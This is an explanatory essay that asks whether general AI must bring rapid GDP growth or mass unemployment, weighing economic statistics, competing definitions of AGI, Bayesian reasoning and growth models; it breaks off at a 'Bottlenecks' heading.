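# Must general AI bring mass unemployment or rapid GDP growth? The arguments and the evidence

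## The inference from economic statistics to general AI

General AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is AI with human-level ability across a wide range of tasks. A stricter definition covers every task a person can do, including physical ones. People also disagree about whether anyone has built such a system. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, which was his third such announcement according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026).

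A common reply to such announcements is to point at the economy. Machines that could do most human work ought to make countries richer at great speed, or put a great many people out of work, and anyone can look up whether either has happened. In steps:

1. If general AI existed, it would bring very rapid economic growth or mass unemployment.
2. Neither has appeared.
3. So general AI does not exist.

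The third step follows from the first two, but the first depends on two assumptions that are easy to miss. One is that the growth or unemployment would have come by now, rather than in ten or thirty years. The other is that it would be of a kind that statistical offices record.

Many accounts of general AI predict both effects together. In *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, Dorrell describes a vision of growth at 20 to 30 percent a year and thinks high unemployment is likely to come with it, at least in the short term. But even people who expect a great deal of computers may not expect rapid growth. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both AI and economics, wrote in 1965 that computers would be able to do anything a man can do, but that productivity would rise without greatly accelerating. Nordhaus (2017) recounts this in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* and disagrees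 with the prediction about productivity.

The best-known growth test comes from Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft. In a February 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Satya Nadella*, he called it "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for AI companies to claim AGI milestones for themselves. He said the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10 percent, with developed countries growing at 5 percent after inflation. Patel noted that in a world economy of about 100 trillion dollars, 10 percent growth would add 10 trillion dollars of output a year. Nadella wanted to watch growth instead of counting AGI milestones, but he did not argue that slow growth proves general AI is absent.

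Later that year, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) came closer to the full inference, using company revenue instead of GDP. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so Patel argued that firms would gladly pay trillions for AI that could do the same work. Patel estimated that AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude short of that because the models lacked the abilities. The factor of 10,000 looks too big, because Microsoft alone was reporting 13 billion dollars a year from AI at the time of the Nadella interview. The gap is more like a few thousandfold at most, which is still large enough to support the argument.

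Nordhaus had already run a more careful set of tests. He defined "singularity" as economic growth above 20 percent a year and asked what US data should look like if the economy were approaching it. For instance, productivity growth should accelerate, and the owners of capital should receive a rising share of income. Four of his six tests were negative or ambiguous. Two were weakly positive, but extending their trends put the threshold a century or more away.

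The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* is a scoreboard that builds on the version Nordhaus published in 2021. It covers 12 US indicators, which do not include unemployment. On 1 July 2026 the lab rated six indicators as neutral, four as mild evidence of a transformation and two as strong evidence, and found nothing decisive overall. Both indicators rated as strong evidence were continuing an old upward trend, which the lab's method deliberately counts as evidence.

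People who agree about the data can still draw different conclusions from it. The economist Torsten Slok wrote in a February 2026 blog post, quoted by Fortune (2026), that "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data," though he allowed that the gains might come after an initial dip. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark also reported in his newsletter, Import AI, that most US data looked ordinary. But he could not reconcile what AI can do with an economy that stays normal, and he took the mismatch as a warning of changes not yet visible.

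### What the statistics measure

A hypothetical town has 1,000 adults: 570 have jobs, 30 have no job but are looking for one, and 400 are neither working nor looking (students, pensioners, parents at home). The workers put in a million hours a year and produce goods and services worth $50 million, of which they receive $30 million in pay. The next year they work the same hours with 3 percent more machines and buildings. Prices rise by 3 percent, and the town's output sells for $52.5 million.

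| Measure | What it is | In the town |
|---|---|---|
| Real GDP growth | Yearly change in the value of goods and services produced, after removing price changes | 5 percent more money, less 3 percent inflation: about 2 percent |
| Labour productivity | Output per hour worked | Rises from 50 dollars to about 51, in first-year prices |
| Total factor productivity (TFP) growth | The part of output growth that more labour or more capital does not explain | About 0.8 percent |
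| Unemployment rate | Share of people working or looking for work who have no job | 30 of 600: 5 percent |
| Labour force participation rate | Share of adults who are working or looking for work | 600 of 1,000: 60 percent |
| Labour share | Fraction of income paid to workers | 30 of 50 million: 60 percent |

To calculate TFP growth, economists weight the growth of each input by its share of income and subtract the total from output growth. Capital receives 40 percent of the town's income and grew by 3 percent, so it accounts for 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 of the 2 points of growth. Hours did not change, so labor added nothing. The remaining 0.8 points are TFP growth, which includes better methods, better technology and anything else the statisticians did not measure.

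Growth and productivity figures are easy to misread. Nadella put the developed world's growth at about 2 percent and wondered whether inflation brought it down to zero, but the 2 percent that economists usually quote is already adjusted for inflation. Labour productivity can rise without new technology. If employers cut hours by 5 percent after a bad year and still sell the same output, output per hour rises by about 5 percent. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* gives this as a reason not to infer technical change from high productivity growth alone.

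The unemployment rate is the statistic most likely to mislead here, because statisticians count people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. If 10 of the town's 30 job-seekers give up, the rate falls from 5 percent to 3.4 percent (20 of 590), even though nobody has found a job. If instead machines take over 60 jobs and the people who held them retire or stay at home without looking for another, employment drops by more than a tenth, from 570 to 510, but the unemployment rate rises only to 5.6 percent. The loss appears in the participation rate, which falls from 60 to 54 percent. Low unemployment is therefore weak evidence against displacement until one has checked participation too.

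The labour share matters because general AI could change who gets the income even if people stay in work. In a model by Restrepo (2025), output eventually grows with computing power, and labour's share of income tends to zero even though some work may remain for humans. Alex Imas, who directs research on AGI economics at Google DeepMind, wrote in a note introducing Imas, Koh and Legg's *The Economics of Intelligence* (2026) that AI will probably affect wages before employment. If so, the unemployment rate would be a late indicator of AI's effects.

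### How fast is rapid, and how many is mass?

US output grows by roughly 2 percent a year, and small departures from that rate compound into very large differences in output. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) therefore advise thinking about how rich a country would be after 15 years before naming a growth rate.

| Yearly growth | Output doubles in about | Output after 15 years | Comparison |
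|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 35 years | 1.3 times | The recent US rate |
| 5 percent | 14 years | 2.1 times | Nadella's mark for developed countries |
| 10 percent | 7 years | 4.2 times | Nadella's mark for the world |
| 20 percent | 4 years | 15 times | Nordhaus's singularity threshold |
| 30 percent | Under 3 years | 51 times | The upper end of what people call explosive growth |

Economies have grown much faster than 2 percent a year without AI. The US economy grew by more than 8 percent in 1950 and by about 7 percent in 1984, both times rebounding from a recession. Japan averaged nine or ten percent a year from the mid-1950s to the early 1970s, largely by catching up with technology that other countries already had. Fast growth has recently been rare in the United States. Between 2002 and 2024, annual growth passed 3.5 percent only in 2004 and 2021, according to *Kurzweilomics Revisited*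 (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

FAI also estimated how high growth would have to be in a single quarter to signal a break. It fitted a simple statistical model to quarterly growth since late 2020 and projected it forward with a 99 percent prediction band. A quarter at an annual rate of 10 percent would fall well outside the band, but one at 5 percent would not. Even a 10 percent quarter would need further scrutiny, since growth can also surge when an economy recovers from a crisis, a war or an epidemic. US output grew at an annual rate above 30 percent in the third quarter of 2020, as businesses reopened after the pandemic shutdowns.

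US unemployment peaks at 6 to 8 percent in milder recessions. It reached double figures in the early 1980s, as the economist Mark Zandi notes in EconoFact's *The U.S. Economy Still the Envy of the World* (2025), hit 10 percent again in 2009, and came close to 15 percent for a month in 2020. In 1933, during the Great Depression, about a quarter of the US labour force was out of work, and Dorrell puts the figure for Germany at just over 30 percent. "Mass unemployment" should mean something closer to the Depression than to a recession, and it should last. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models what a clear positive result would look like. In its extreme scenario for 2030, output grows at 15 percent a year, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and the labour share has fallen from 60 to 45 percent.

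### The inference as a matter of probability

Hardly anyone needs the first premise to be certain. A more reasonable version holds that quiet statistics are less likely if general AI exists than if it does not, so seeing them should lower one's belief that it exists. Bayes' rule gives the amount. Let *b* be the belief beforehand, *p* the probability of quiet statistics if general AI exists, and *q* their probability if it does not. Then

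new belief = (*b* × *p*) / (*b* × *p* + (1 − *b*) × *q*)

Made-up numbers can illustrate the rule. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that general AI has existed for two years. They expect new technology to spread slowly, so they give normal unemployment and GDP growth a probability of 0.8 even if general AI exists. If it doesn't, the probability is 0.98, leaving a 0.02 chance that an ordinary crisis or boom disturbs the figures. Seeing normal figures then lowers their belief that general AI exists only slightly, from 50 percent to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.98), or about 45 percent.

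If the statistics still show nothing unusual after twenty years, *p* drops to 0.2, because general AI would be unlikely to go that long without affecting them. An upheaval from ordinary causes has also had more time to occur, so *q* is 0.9. Someone who started at 50 percent would now be at about 18 percent. Someone who started at 90 percent, perhaps after using the system every day, would still be at 67 percent.

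The strength of this inference depends almost entirely on how long one expects general AI to take to affect the economy, and estimates differ widely. Patel argues that people cite slow adoption to excuse abilities that AI lacks. An AI with a human's abilities, he says, could read a firm's files in minutes, and he expects firms to take it on more easily than they hire a person. Cunningham (2026), in *Taking AGI Literally*, applies the strict definition, under which AI can do every human task, and supposes that the supply of such labour doubles each year. He calculates that even if actual output closed only 3.5 percent of the gap to potential output each year, it would be well over double its starting level after five years. Someone persuaded by this might set *p* at 0.05 after only two years, which would lower the even bet to 5 percent. Moll and Imas expect a much longer delay. They think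 an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they call growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. On their view, growth figures would probably be quiet for now whether or not general AI existed.

If Huang was right in early September 2026, general AI existed for less than four weeks of the third quarter, so that quarter's GDP figure is almost no evidence for or against the claim.

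A sudden surge in growth or unemployment would be much stronger evidence about whether general AI exists than the absence of one. In the same invented two-year example, a surge has a probability of 0.2 with general AI and 0.02 without it, so seeing one would raise the probability of general AI from 50 to 91 percent. That result depends heavily on the 0.02, which may be too low, given that unemployment surged during the pandemic in 2020. With 0.1 instead, the probability would rise to 67 percent.

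An indicator that moves before growth does would avoid much of the delay. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg to watch real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so it takes higher interest rates to persuade them, and rates should rise before the growth arrives. Halperin's rule of thumb is one extra percentage point on real rates for each extra point of expected growth. Real rates have climbed by three to four points since 2021 but remain far below the roughly 10 percent that he associates with the AI companies' boldest forecasts. However, interest rates reflect what investors expect of AI, and investors may be wrong.

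Halperin's own view that AGI has not arrived rests partly on more direct evidence. He asked GPT-5.6, an older model than the one Huang was praising, to move his iTunes playlists to Spotify. The model completed the task, but he had to supervise it for three hours.

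## Whether economic impact is part of what "general AI" means

Halperin judged GPT-5.6 by how well it could move his playlists, while Nadella wants to judge AI by how fast the world economy grows. A system could easily pass one of these tests and fail the other.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, sort definitions of general AI into three groups, based on a system's effect on the world, its behaviour in controlled settings such as exams, or its inner workings, meaning whether it understands and reasons as people do. The earliest known definition combined all three. In 1997 Mark Gubrud, writing about military technology, described AI systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. According to Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring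 Progress Toward AGI*, Shane Legg coined the term independently in 2001 to mean a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. His definition does not mention industry.

### Effects, tests and inner workings

The best-known definition of AGI by its economic effect comes from OpenAI, whose 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly also used a cruder threshold, AI that can generate 100 billion dollars in profit. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) rejects that approach because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can also earn billions. OpenAI has since become vaguer. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time (Scientific American, *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's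 the Finish Line?*). *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), the company's current statement of principles, still gives its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits everyone but does not define the term.

If general AI means AI that has taken over most paid work, it is nearly safe to infer from unchanged economic statistics that general AI is not here, because a change that large would almost certainly affect output, employment or wages. But that conclusion means only that AI has not yet taken over most paid work, which everybody already knew, and it doesn't settle what AI systems can do.

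Hendrycks and colleagues prefer to define AGI through tests, as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They test ten broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, taken from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence. Each ability counts for a tenth of the total score, and they adapt the tests from ones psychologists use on people. In October 2025 they scored GPT-4 at 27 percent and the much newer GPT-5 at 57 percent. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, propose a similar scheme with a different list of ten abilities. They would compare each system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.

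Neither group offers its scores as a forecast of GDP. Hendrycks and colleagues, who include the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, write that their definition concerns human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI. They leave out physical skills and the specialised know-how that employers pay for. Burnell and colleagues recommend separate trials in real workflows to anyone who wants to predict economic effects. So if general AI is defined by tests, economic statistics are relevant only on the further assumption that firms would put a high-scoring system to work soon and on a large scale.

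If general AI is defined by its inner workings, economic impact is even less closely tied to it. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin brought up the old example of a look-up table large enough to hold a suitable reply to every possible input. Such a table could do any task that runs through a keyboard, but nobody would call it intelligent. If a firm rented it out as an office worker, GDP would rise just as much as if the table understood what it was doing. On a view like Maudlin's, then, even an enormous boom would not show that general AI had arrived, and a quiet economy would not rule out a machine that truly understood things but was slow or costly.

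Whether a system counts as general AI can depend on the definition used. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Of the six positions considered, only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on a ranked scale of capabilities, psychological test profiles or efficiency at learning new skills did not. Under the economic definition, the claim could not be judged without evidence that AI was replacing labour, and the sixth position rules out yes-or-no verdicts. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, so the exact tally deserves little weight.

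Small changes in wording matter too. In survey results that Aguilera Briones cites, the median expert expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. In the same literature, full automation of labour reaches even odds only in 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, though most readers would take the two phrases to mean much the same thing.

### The case that general AI is already here

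In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that the language models of the time were already general AI. Earlier AI systems did one job each, such as playing chess (Deep Blue) or diagnosing bacterial infections (MYCIN, from the 1970s). ChatGPT and its rivals could discuss almost any topic, switch between tasks and languages, handle images as well as text, and pick up a new task from an instruction or a few examples. They were unreliable, but by later standards so was ENIAC, the 1945 machine now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer. On that analogy, we shouldn't expect general AI to show up in the GDP figures for 2023, any more than we would expect the computer to show up in those for 1946.

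Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed testing AI by whether it could turn $100,000 into $1 million online. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought it dubious to equate "capable" with "capitalist." They also suspected that some people denied AGI's arrival because they feared for workers, and so confused what AI is with what it ought to be. Neither remark answers a reader who doesn't have that fear but wonders why such a capable system has not changed more. In 2023 the easy answer was that, as they conceded, the models were not fully qualified to be lawyers or doctors even when they passed the exams.

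Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, objected that generality is not enough if a system is not reliably correct. They proposed five levels of AI performance and put the general-purpose models of 2023 on the lowest, "Emerging", which is roughly the ability of an unskilled person. OpenAI's definition seemed to them to fit the fourth level, "Exceptional", where a system matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. Someone who announced AGI in 2023 and someone who was still waiting for it by OpenAI's definition were therefore both using the term correctly by their own definitions, which were three levels apart.

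In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues made the argument again in *Nature*, with evidence from better models. Their article, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answers yes. They point out that people infer one another's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, and argue that people should judge machines the same way. No human knows everything or can do every task, so they argue that a generally intelligent machine need not either. They sort the evidence into three ascending tiers: ordinary conversation; expert work, such as gold-medal performance at olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields; and revolutionary discoveries, which few humans ever make. They hold that the leading models have passed all but the top tier.

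They also answer economic objections, as Johnson reports in the University of California's account of the article. They argue that industry leaders often set their standards by profitability and so demand perfect reliability or instant learning, which nobody requires of individual people. In their view, speed, efficiency and profit may result from general intelligence but do not define it.

This answer seems right as a point about meaning, since a retired professor may produce nothing that GDP records and still be just as intelligent. But it addresses only people who make profit part of the definition. Others treat profit as evidence, much as a doctor who finds no fever may doubt that a patient has an infection without thinking that "infection" means "fever". Hundreds of millions of ordinary adults are intelligent enough to hold jobs, and anyone can rent the models, unlike the professor.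 If the models match an ordinary adult, firms should have less need to employ one.

One possible explanation is that Chen and colleagues leave autonomy out of their definition, while OpenAI's requires it. In passages that readers quoted on Daily Nous, they grant that present models do not form their own goals and that even coding agents typically act only when a user starts them. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered when asked, and conclude that intelligence does not require autonomy. An oracle needs somebody to bring it questions and act on the answers, so it could make workers more productive without replacing many of them. The comparison fits less well the longer agents work unattended. Memory may also be part of the explanation. Hendrycks and colleagues remark that a system that scored 90 percent overall but zero on long-term memory storage would have a form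 of amnesia. A person with severe amnesia can be highly intelligent and still unable to hold most jobs.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of a reply published in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining the term. They write that it originally meant robust and flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones. They argue that benchmarks cannot establish such competence, partly because developers train models to do well on them. They add that similar outputs can come from very different processes. When researchers had people and language models rate the reliability of news sources, the models often reached the same classifications as people, but tended to give confident verdicts where the evidence was thin and people withheld judgment. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophical blog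 post, similarly complains that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as though they were the same.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also reject economic definitions, listing "a large share of economically useful human work" among the redefinitions of recent years. But they cite economic findings against Chen and colleagues. One is an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. Another is a report that only a minority of firms see meaningful returns from AI, which they find hard to reconcile with general intelligence. This is a cautious form of the inference from statistics. It is consistent with rejecting economic definitions, because economic impact can be evidence of general intelligence without being part of its definition.

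The evidence is weak, however. Acemoglu's figure is a model's forecast, not a measurement. The model assumes that AI can profitably take over only a few tasks, so its forecast is not independent evidence that AI can do little. The studies of workplace tasks that they cite date from 2023, long before the models now in dispute. Their history of the term is also slightly oversimplified, because Gubrud had industrial operations in mind from the start.

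### Whether the definition describes the AI or the world

Narayanan and Kapoor are more sympathetic to OpenAI's definition than Chen or Marcus is. They are interested in AI's effects, and they agree that AI which outperformed people at most valuable work would unquestionably matter. *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025), a blog post, also supports an economic definition, but for a different reason. It argues that intelligence is made up of distinct capabilities, so computer scientists have no single general quality to look for.

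Narayanan and Kapoor object that such a definition describes the state of the world and not the AI system. How well AI does a job depends on the products people build around it, how firms organise their work and what the law allows. In their example, part of a medical researcher's job is running experiments on people, and society should not and will not let AI do this on a large scale by itself. An AI could not then do the whole job, however capable it was. They say it is a category error to test a system alone in a laboratory to find out whether it outperforms people at work.

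Their claim that general AI could be recognized only in hindsight follows from this. If general AI means AI that transforms the economy, and the transformation depends on what people do after the system's release, then examining the system on release day cannot settle whether it is general AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread, so little economic change by the second year would not settle the question either.

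Another difficulty with "most economically valuable work" is that the phrase refers to different work in each generation. As machines take over a task, it becomes cheaper, and people move to tasks that machines have not taken over. Most people in 1800 worked on the land, and machines now do most of that work in rich countries, but no one considers those machines general AI.

Morris and colleagues distinguish AI that has replaced labour from AI that could replace it. They advise defining AGI by the capability, because deployment also depends on legal, social and ethical hurdles unrelated to what the system can do. An employer could test the capability by giving the AI and the staff the same assignments and comparing the results. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this would work, because no trial reproduces the messiness of a real job, so people would not know what the system could do until it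 was in use everywhere. Their objection seems too strong for translation or programming, where a client can compare two finished products, but it is more convincing for jobs that consist of dealing with the same people over months or years.

### Every task, physical ones included

Cunningham's definition is much more demanding. His AGI has to equal any human at any task, however rare the skill, and it does manual work by controlling robots. It would therefore have to match both the best surgeon and the best violin maker. Hendrycks and colleagues expressly do not require the combined skills of all educated people, and Chen and colleagues require only those an individual has.

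The physical part matters most for the economy. Chen and colleagues point out that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and that his physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. They are right, but an economy with a million AIs as intelligent as Hawking, all without bodies, would still need people to lay bricks and change bandages. Under Cunningham's definition, machines could do that work too. If production still depended on a task that only people could do, he would conclude that AGI had not arrived. His definition therefore rules out one of the main reasons for expecting slow growth.

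A machine might be able to do every task and still cost more than the people who do them now, so a definition of general AI based only on capability leaves its price open. Cunningham deals with this by making a separate assumption about numbers. He starts with 100 million human-equivalent AIs, roughly the number of high-end AI chips he expects to exist by 2030. Hendrycks and colleagues include price in the definition of a separate term, "Replacement AI", which performs almost all tasks, including physical ones, more effectively and more affordably than people, and so makes human labour economically obsolete. This is closer than "AGI" to what people have in mind when they predict an immediate upheaval. Cunningham is unsure how much of his disagreement with economists who expect less disruption comes from differing definitions.

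The inference from statistics is strongest with a definition like Cunningham's, but people also need it least there, because asking a robot to find and repair a leak in an old house shows more directly than GDP figures that no machine can yet do every physical job.

### Four imagined systems

Suppose four developers have each built the same system, and the four cases differ only in the system's circumstances. The system can do any job a competent adult can, including physical ones, learns as it works, and needs no supervision.

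| Circumstances | General AI by cognitive tests? | General AI by OpenAI's 2018 wording, taken as work actually done? | Visible in growth or unemployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It costs 200 dollars an hour to run, and a worker costs 40 | Yes | No | Hardly, until the price falls |
| Its developer keeps it inside the laboratory | Yes | No | Hardly |
| The law bars it from most jobs | Yes | No | A little, through the jobs left open |
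| It costs 2 dollars an hour and may do any job | Yes | Yes, once employers use it widely | Probably, but people dispute how soon and how strongly |

Cunningham's definition concerns only what the system can do, so the system would count as general AI in all four rows if it also had the rarest human skills, and in none otherwise. A definition based on the system's inner workings would also give the same answer in every row.

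*From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate AGI, notes that a machine could be generally intelligent but economically useless because it was too expensive to run. If it cost 200 dollars an hour, firms would use it in place of specialists who charge more, and perhaps at night or in emergencies, but not to answer the telephone. The cost may not stay that high, though. If it halved every year, it would be 25 dollars an hour after three years, well below a human worker's 40. High running costs could keep general AI from showing up in economic statistics for a while, but probably not for a generation.

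*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that a developer might keep its system in the laboratory for legal, regulatory or strategic reasons. If it ran 100,000 copies there, they would add less than 0.1% to a US labour force of about 170 million. The copies might matter far more than their number suggests if they did research, but their discoveries would affect GDP figures only after somebody had turned them into products.

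If general AI is defined by its economic effects, a parliament could make it cease to exist by barring it from most jobs, and bring it back by repealing the ban, without any change to the system itself. This is a good reason to keep legal permission out of the definition. Cunningham doubts that such a ban would hold for long, because the gains from evading it would grow with the AI's abilities.

A lack of economic impact is good evidence that a system is not capable only if the system is cheap and unrestricted. If anyone could hire a supposedly competent AI worker for 2 dollars an hour, and years passed with no visible effect on output, wages or employment, it would be reasonable to doubt that the system could do the work.

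The models people argued about in 2026 are closer to this last system than to the other three, at least for desk work. Companies sell them to the public, often for less than an hour's wage a month, and the law lets them do most office tasks. Cost, secrecy and legal bans therefore do little to explain why the economic statistics look ordinary, unless the claim is about unreleased models. Slow adoption, gains that GDP does not measure, and abilities the models still lack are more promising explanations. Chen and colleagues could accept all of these without giving up their claim, because they never said the models could do every job.

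### Where the picture of sudden upheaval comes from

Fiction depicted general AI long before companies sold anything like it. Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.: Rossum's Universal Robots*, which gave English the word "robot", is about labour. In the opening scene, the factory manager Domin explains that making artificial workers is the same as making gasoline motors. The process should be simple and the product practical, and a working machine doesn't need to play the piano or feel happy. He looks forward to a time, only years away, when robots will produce so much that goods cost next to nothing and people no longer have to work. Rapid growth in output and the end of employment arrive together, as they do in the first premise of the inference. Domin's robots, which later revolt and exterminate humanity, are also cheap, plentiful and allowed to do any job, so they correspond to the last of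 the four imagined systems.

In the German film *Master of the World* (1934), a manufacturer hopes that "machine men" will take over dangerous mining work and improve workers' lives. In the Soviet film *Loss of Sensation* (1935), an engineer expects robots to make goods so cheap that capitalism will fall. Buckup (2016) argues in *The surprising link between science fiction and economic history* that science fiction reflects the hopes and fears of its own time. Both films fit that description, as they appeared during the Great Depression, when many people had recently lost their jobs.

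In other stories, thinking machines fit into a world of ordinary work. Two human engineers work alongside a robot on Mercury in Isaac Asimov's "Runaround" (1942). In *Star Wars* (1977), a family buys two intelligent robots to help on the farm but still has to work there. Gravestein's *We Are Living In The Age of Science-Fiction* mentions the film *Her* (2013) as a far-fetched idea that has since come true. In the film, a man falls in love with his AI assistant. He also has an office job writing personal letters for other people, which the assistant could obviously do.

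A story like *Her* shows that one can imagine human-level AI alongside ordinary employment. That counts against the claim that general AI *must* bring mass unemployment, if "must" means that anything else is inconceivable. It is weaker evidence that the combination could last in a real economy, because a storyteller can leave out whatever would make it fail. For example, the film does not explain why a letter-writing company still employs a man when software could write the letters. Its customers may want a human author, or the company may not have replaced him yet.

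Fiction is no guide to which outcome is likely, because writers choose events that make a good plot. A robot uprising makes a better plot than twenty years of slightly faster productivity growth, so the number of films about uprisings is not evidence that one will happen.

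## Whether general AI must speed up growth

Economists have their own reasons for expecting general AI to speed up growth. In the standard account, a country's output depends on its capital (machines, buildings, software), its labour and its technology. Firms can buy more machines, but they can't expand the country's workforce in the same way. General AI would remove that limit, since firms could buy AI workers much as they buy machines. The usual reply is that AI may do most of the work but not all of it, and the remaining work will then limit how fast output can grow.

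### AI as extra labour

Economists often write the relation between inputs and output as

*Y* = *A* × *K*^(1/3) × *L*^(2/3)

where *Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *A* is the level of technology, or total factor productivity. The exponents are roughly the shares of income that go to capital and to labour. If capital and labour both double, output doubles. If only labour doubles, output is multiplied by 2^(2/3), which is 1.59. The rise is 59 percent rather than 100 because twice as many workers have to share the same machines and buildings.

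Cunningham defines AGI as AI that can do every human task, and he puts it into this equation as labour. In his draft, he writes that if the supply of labour doubles each year, GDP grows by a third each year. The correct figure is 59 percent, so this slip understates his case.

The growth would take a few years to build up, though. Cunningham assumes for simplicity that his first 100 million AIs are all in the United States, alongside about 170 million human workers. When the AIs double to 200 million, the combined workforce grows from 270 to 370 million, or 37 percent, and output rises by 23 percent. At the fourth doubling, the workforce grows by 82 percent and output by 49 percent.

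Cunningham's argument relies on AI adding workers, not on AI being cleverer than people, so he sets aside the objections that humans are already near the limits of intelligence and that IQ is only loosely related to pay. He gives more attention to the objection that firms can already hire cheap labour online but buy rather little of it. He answers that most of that labour is of a different quality, and that many people do well-paid jobs entirely over the internet.

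### Two feedback loops

The arithmetic so far leaves capital and technology as they were. Both would grow too, because people invest part of any extra output.

Capital would at first grow more slowly than AI labour. If a country invests a fifth of its output, and its capital is worth two and a half years of output, then capital can grow by at most 8 percent a year (0.2 / 2.5), less wear and tear. As AI labour raises output, the same fifth buys more machines each year, and capital starts to catch up. Cunningham expects output to be roughly doubling every year before long, and to continue doing so until land, energy or minerals run short.

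The chips that AI workers run on also have to be paid for out of investment. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculate how cheap an AI worker would have to be for investment alone, without better technology, to produce growth above 30 percent a year. In a country that saves 20 percent of its income, an AI worker could cost at most about 15,000 dollars. Their rough estimate of the actual cost is also about 15,000 dollars, based on 2023 chip prices and a guess at how much computation a human brain does, and leaving out the cost of robot bodies. If the brain does ten times more computation, which is within the range they consider, the condition fails at 2023 prices. But they expected hardware prices to halve every two and a half years, which would close a tenfold gap in a little over eight years.

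In the other loop, better technology raises output, which pays for more research, which improves technology further. This loop has been weak because ideas get harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate for the United States implying that each doubling of research effort eventually improves technology by about 25 percent.

Whether growth accelerates depends on what happens when people double everything that money can buy. Today that means machines and research, but not workers. Doubling the machines raises output by 26 percent (2^(1/3)), and doubling research raises it another 25 percent, for a total increase of 57 percent. Because output less than doubles, each round of reinvestment raises it by a smaller percentage than the one before. If money can buy AI workers as well, doubling machines and workers doubles output, and doubling research brings it to two and a half times its original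 level. Each round then raises output by a larger percentage than the one before, so growth speeds up. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that this would still happen if things nobody can make more of, such as land, accounted for up to about a third of production.

Cunningham also does a calculation using a well-known model by the economist Charles Jones, in which productivity growth is proportional to growth in the number of researchers. If AI raised the growth of the research workforce from 5 to 100 percent a year, productivity would eventually grow 20 times as fast, though in this kind of model productivity growth takes several years to reach its new rate.

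Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that the same loop operated for most of the last 10,000 years, as new ideas raised output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. World growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent. From about 1880, people in the richest countries began to have fewer children as they grew richer. More output no longer meant more people, and growth there settled at about 2 percent per head. AI workers could restore the loop, because more output would pay for more of them.

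A simple curve fitted to this history reaches infinite world output by 2047. Davidson does not offer this as a forecast, and data on ancient economies are poor. He concludes only that 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule out another acceleration.

The loop through production seems to matter more than the one through research. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the models, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically by itself. Automating research would speed up the transformation but might not cause it alone.

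People who make these arguments are still unsure of the conclusion. Davidson calls growth above 30 percent a year by 2100 "plausible but far from certain". According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he tentatively gives it a 30 percent chance if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. They think it is about as likely as not this century, given AI that can do nearly all human work, and consider odds below 20 percent unreasonably low. *The Great Inflection?* is a 2023 debate between Besiroglu and the economist Matt Clancy about whether AI that can do most or all human tasks would lead to growth at ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade. Besiroglu put the chance at 65 percent, and Clancy put it at 10 to 20 percent.

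Most economists would probably predict slower growth. In a survey that Davidson cites, every expert thought there was a 90 percent chance that growth per head would average less than 5 percent a year to 2100. But the survey included no questions about explosive growth and no mention of advanced AI, so it doesn't show what they would predict if AI could do everyone's job.

### Bottlenecks
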